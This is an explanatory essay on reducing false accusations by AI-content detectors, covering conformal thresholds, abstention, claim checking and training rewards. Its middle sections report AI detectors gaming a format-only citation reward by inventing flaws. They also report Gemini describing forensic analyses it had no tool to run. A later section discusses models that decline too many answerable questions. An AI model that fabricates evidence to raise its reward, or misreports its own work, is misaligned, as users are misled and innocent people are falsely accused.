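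The system flags a text only if its p-value is at most α, the largest acceptable rate of false flags. If new human texts come from the same mix as the old ones, the chance of flagging one is no more than α. This is a form of conformal prediction, which *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies to detecting machine-written text. With m old human texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (m + 1), so a limit of 0.25% requires at least 399 of them.

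Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, show why the mix matters. They measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and set thresholds meant to flag 5% of human texts. For Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models, they got these results:

| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, threshold set at 200 tokens | Human texts flagged, threshold set for each length | Machine texts caught, threshold set for each length |
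|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 5.0% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |

A detector of this kind averages a measurement over all the tokens. Averages over ten tokens vary much more than averages over 200, so more short human texts cross a fixed threshold by chance. Two other detectors instead gave lower scores to short human texts, so a threshold set on long texts flagged only 1% to 2% of ten-token texts, and the detectors lost most of their power to detect AI text.

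Janga and Zhan then added a rule for abstaining. If a detector catches too little machine text at a given length, the system answers that there is insufficient evidence for any text of that length, whatever its score. Only Binoculars at 200 tokens could give verdicts when they required a detector to catch at least half of the machine text, and no detector could at any length when they required 80%.

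Even Binoculars at 200 tokens has a ratio of only 59.1 / 5.0, or about 12, far below the 361 required for an accusation at k = 19. If 5% of essays were machine-written, roughly three in five of its accusations would be false.

The guarantee also does not protect every kind of writer. At 50 tokens, one detector's threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of the news texts, though the combined rate was close to 5%. A student who writes like an encyclopedia could therefore be wrongly flagged more often than the combined rate suggests.

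A detector's error rate also depends on the language of the text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one publicly available detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. When the researchers used human Kazakh writing to set thresholds, the detectors that needed no training flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of new human passages, but they missed much of the machine-generated text.

Some commercial tools already offer a cautious middle answer. GPTZero and Pangram both label text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", and GPTZero adds low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both tools on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed and found that the "AI" label produced very few false positives. GPTZero's false positive rate rose somewhat when "Mixed" also counted as AI use. An admissions officer who treats "Mixed" as an accusation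 would undo part of the caution built into the tool.

### Withheld verdicts on images

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, built an image detector that withholds its verdict when its uncertainty is too high. They trained it on fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion. The detector calculates its uncertainty by combining several measures, such as how much its answer varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off and how far the image is from anything in its training data.

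On fakes from unfamiliar generators, the system withheld about 70% of its wrong verdicts. Nearly all the wrong verdicts were missed fakes. Before any withholding, the main version of the detector missed 17,601 of 24,000 fakes from four unfamiliar generators and flagged only 67 of 24,000 photographs. The experiment therefore shows that abstention can keep a detector from calling fakes real. It barely tests false accusations, particularly because the photographs came from ImageNet, the same research collection used in training.

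### Withholding one claim at a time

A system can also keep the reasons that pass a check and delete the rest. The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) splits a language model's answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and removes those below a threshold. One version scores a claim by how often the model repeats it when asked again. On some sets of questions, this filtering made answers 20% to 50% more correct and kept most of the claims.

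*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains how to choose the threshold. For each of n answers that people have checked, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would leave only true claims. The developer then sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α). With 99 answers and α at 10%, this is the 90th. A new answer of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of containing only true claims.

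A detector's reasons should be scored by comparing each claim with the picture. Repetition would be a poor measure, because a detector may repeat a stock phrase such as "inconsistent lighting" every time.

The check should also cover relevance. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and counts only the supported ones. For an authentic photograph, the claim that a normal hand has a sixth finger would be non-factual, "the skin looks unnatural" would be unverifiable, and pointing to ordinary blur would be irrelevant.

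If the checker rejects every flaw the system names, the system should drop the verdict too, because keeping it would hide how weak the case is. The checker must then be much more accurate, because one surviving flaw is enough to sustain the accusation. Suppose a system claims three nonexistent flaws in an authentic photograph, and the checker has an independent 80% chance of rejecting each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten flaws, it is 89%. To reduce it to 5% with three flaws, the checker would have to reject 98.3% of false claims.

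A developer could avoid this problem by setting the threshold on whole photographs instead of single claims. The system would list flaws in several hundred authentic photographs, and the developer would record the highest flaw score in each. Setting the threshold above almost all of these scores would directly limit false accusations, however many flaws the system listed. This is only a proposal, though it uses the same calculation as the text detectors.

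The rule would also suppress some correct accusations, because some fakes have no visible flaw. A system that relies on an invisible trace, as EviDet partly does, could report the measurement and its known error rate without describing a visible flaw.

### Rewards and penalties in training

*Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) trained a video detector by reinforcement learning with a small penalty for false accusations. A correct verdict earned 1 point, a missed fake earned 0, and calling a real video fake lost 0.2. Without the penalty, the detector caught 99.1% of fakes instead of 88.4%, but its overall accuracy fell from 91.0% to 76.2%. The test used equal numbers of real and fake videos, so these figures imply that the share of real videos called fake rose from about 6% to about 47%.

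The 0.2-point penalty made a surprisingly large difference. With only two possible answers, it raises the ideal threshold for an accusation from 50% to just 55%. It probably worked by stopping the detector from answering "fake" more and more often during training. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors develop this bias because one artifact is enough to call a video fake, while calling it real means ruling out every possible flaw.

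A second reward gave the detector points for citing up to three regions of the video. It checked only that each citation had the right format, not that anything was wrong there. With the weights in the paper, a false accusation loses 0.16 points, but citing three regions adds about 0.28. Inventing three flaws therefore raises the score for a false accusation from −0.16 to 0.12. A correct verdict still scores far higher.

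Developers disagree about whether to apply a reward for locating edits to authentic pictures, which have none. *ForgeryVCR* (2026) applies it only to manipulated images. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to authentic ones, where the detector earns it only by naming no edited region. Removing the reward lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 69.8%, and the detector called too many images forged. But this test removed the reward for forged images too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of applying it to authentic ones.

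The detector can zoom in on a picture and run 22 forensic tools. In training, it earns a separate reward for giving sound reasons for its verdict. A Qwen model checks that any visible flaw the detector cites is in the image and that the detector has described the tools' output correctly. For authentic images, the Qwen model checks that the detector ran at least one tool and correctly interpreted the result as normal.

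Without the reward for sound reasons, the detector's F1 score fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. But among forged images it correctly flagged, the share of explanations with at least one fabricated claim tripled, from 7.2% to 21.6%.

Across 200 authentic and forged images, 11.5% of the full system's explanations contained a fabricated claim, compared with 44.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini sometimes described the results of a forensic analysis that it had no tool to run. The comparison somewhat favours the trained detector, because the same Qwen model supplied rewards in training and later graded the explanations. Three people who graded 50 samples broadly agreed with its grades. Tan and colleagues don't give a separate fabrication rate for authentic images that their detector called forged.

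### A possible training setup

A developer could combine these methods with the accusation threshold. At least half of the training items would be authentic, including compressed news pictures, portraits with blurred backgrounds and writing by people who learned the language late. The system would see each item with a neutral question and with a leading one, such as "Why is this fake?", and the wording would make no difference to the score:

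| Part of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct accusation | +1 |
| "No reliable evidence" | 0 |
| False accusation | −19 |
| Each supported flaw, up to three | +0.1 |
| Each unsupported claim | −0.9 |

The last two rows apply the same threshold rule to individual claims. Stating a flaw raises the expected score only if the chance that it is supported is above 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 90%. An accusation against a fake with two supported flaws and one invented flaw would earn 0.3 points, and leaving out the invented flaw would raise this to 1.2. Calling an authentic photograph fake because of a sixth finger would lose 19.9 points, even if the user had asked for flaws.

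A penalty of 19 from the start of training might teach the system to always abstain, since abstaining never loses points. The developer could start with a small penalty and raise it gradually while checking how many fakes the system still catches. People, or a model from another company, would check the claims without knowing the verdict.

The separate parts have been through very different amounts of testing:

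| Part | Already tried | Proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for false accusations | 0.2 points, by Li and colleagues | 19 points, raised gradually |
| Abstention | An extra answer in the prompt, by Ji and colleagues; a rule based on length, by Janga and Zhan | A scored answer during training |
| Checked reasons | A reward from a judge model, by Tan and colleagues | A penalty for each unsupported claim |
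| Leading questions | Prompts that produce bad examples, by Zhou and colleagues | Practice in answering them without inventing flaws |

### What companies tell users

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a public summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, acknowledges that ChatGPT hallucinates but gives no rule for checking whether a photograph is real. OpenAI's help page is more specific, but its warning covers only writing.

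Google describes Gemini as checking for a watermark and then using its own reasoning, which comes closer to a procedure. But a chatbot could follow it exactly and still accuse a photographer of fakery because of an odd-looking shadow. Grok's reply to RTÉ about its methods isn't a statement of xAI's policy.

A stricter rule would have the assistant rely on records rather than on how a picture looks. If a watermark or a signed record of the file's history showed that somebody had used AI, the assistant would report this and add that it might reflect only a small edit. If a news agency had published the picture, the assistant would link to the published copy. If the assistant found neither, it would say it had no reliable evidence, and it wouldn't list details that merely looked strange. The rule would still depend on the accuracy of the watermark reader, and Google's has apparently made mistakes.

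### The cost of withholding

Training systems to withhold accusations lets more fakes through. Even with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, Binoculars misses about 41% of machine texts with 200 tokens and nearly 90% of those with ten. Limiting false flags to 0.25% of human texts would make it miss more.

A newsroom can reduce this downside by sending withheld cases to a person. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated groups of detectors whose reviewers had time to check 10% of the items. Checking the items on which the detectors disagreed most found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than checking the items whose average score was least certain, because detectors can disagree a lot while their average still clearly favours one answer. The simulation used artificial scores and no real detector.

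Somebody who asks a chatbot about a post on X has no such reviewer, so some fakes will go unlabelled. A platform that considers this worse than a few false accusations can choose a lower k, but it should say so.

Constant abstention could also spread doubt. Labeling every news photograph "Undecided" might act like the general reminder about deepfakes in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment. That reminder lowered ratings of the official's guilt even though the video was real. Systems can learn to abstain too much. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that in development, the model trained with its full method declined 29.2% of the questions it should have answered (its false-abstention rate).

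The wording might help. "The Associated Press published this photograph on 26 July 2025" answers the user's question, and "I can't tell from the pixels" at least makes clear that the limit is in the method. An experiment could test whether people hear the second sentence as neutral or as a hint that the photograph is fake.

The most technical objection is that confidence estimates fail on output from new generators. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) finds that with a fixed threshold, the main risk is that fakes from new generators pass as human work.

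The advantage of setting a threshold only on authentic content is that a new generator can't change how many authentic items cross it. A new generator can still make accusations less trustworthy if the detector catches a smaller share of fakes. If a detector wrongly flags 0.25% of real photographs and its catch rate falls from 90% to 20%, the ratio of its catch rate to its false-flag rate falls from about 360 to 80. If 5% of the images checked are fake, an accusation would then be right about 81% of the time instead of 95%.

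*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) proposes recalibration, which corrects a detector's decision threshold without retraining it. If the correction makes the detector more likely to flag new fakes, it also makes it more likely to flag real photographs, so the developer would have to test it again on fresh authentic material.

New kinds of authentic content pose the bigger risk of false accusations. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that human writing is too varied for any training collection to represent. They prove that a classifier can be almost perfect on its training texts and still have an error many times larger on human writing in general. The proof does not show that every detector has this problem.

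Their alternative is to train a detector to recognise machine text and treat anything different enough as human. This helps protect unusual writers from false accusations, but it can also let through text from a new language model with an unfamiliar style. On one collection, at a setting that caught 95% of machine texts, the detector still flagged 8.9% of human ones. If 5% of texts were machine-written and a false accusation carried a penalty of 19, the limit on that error rate would be about 0.26%.
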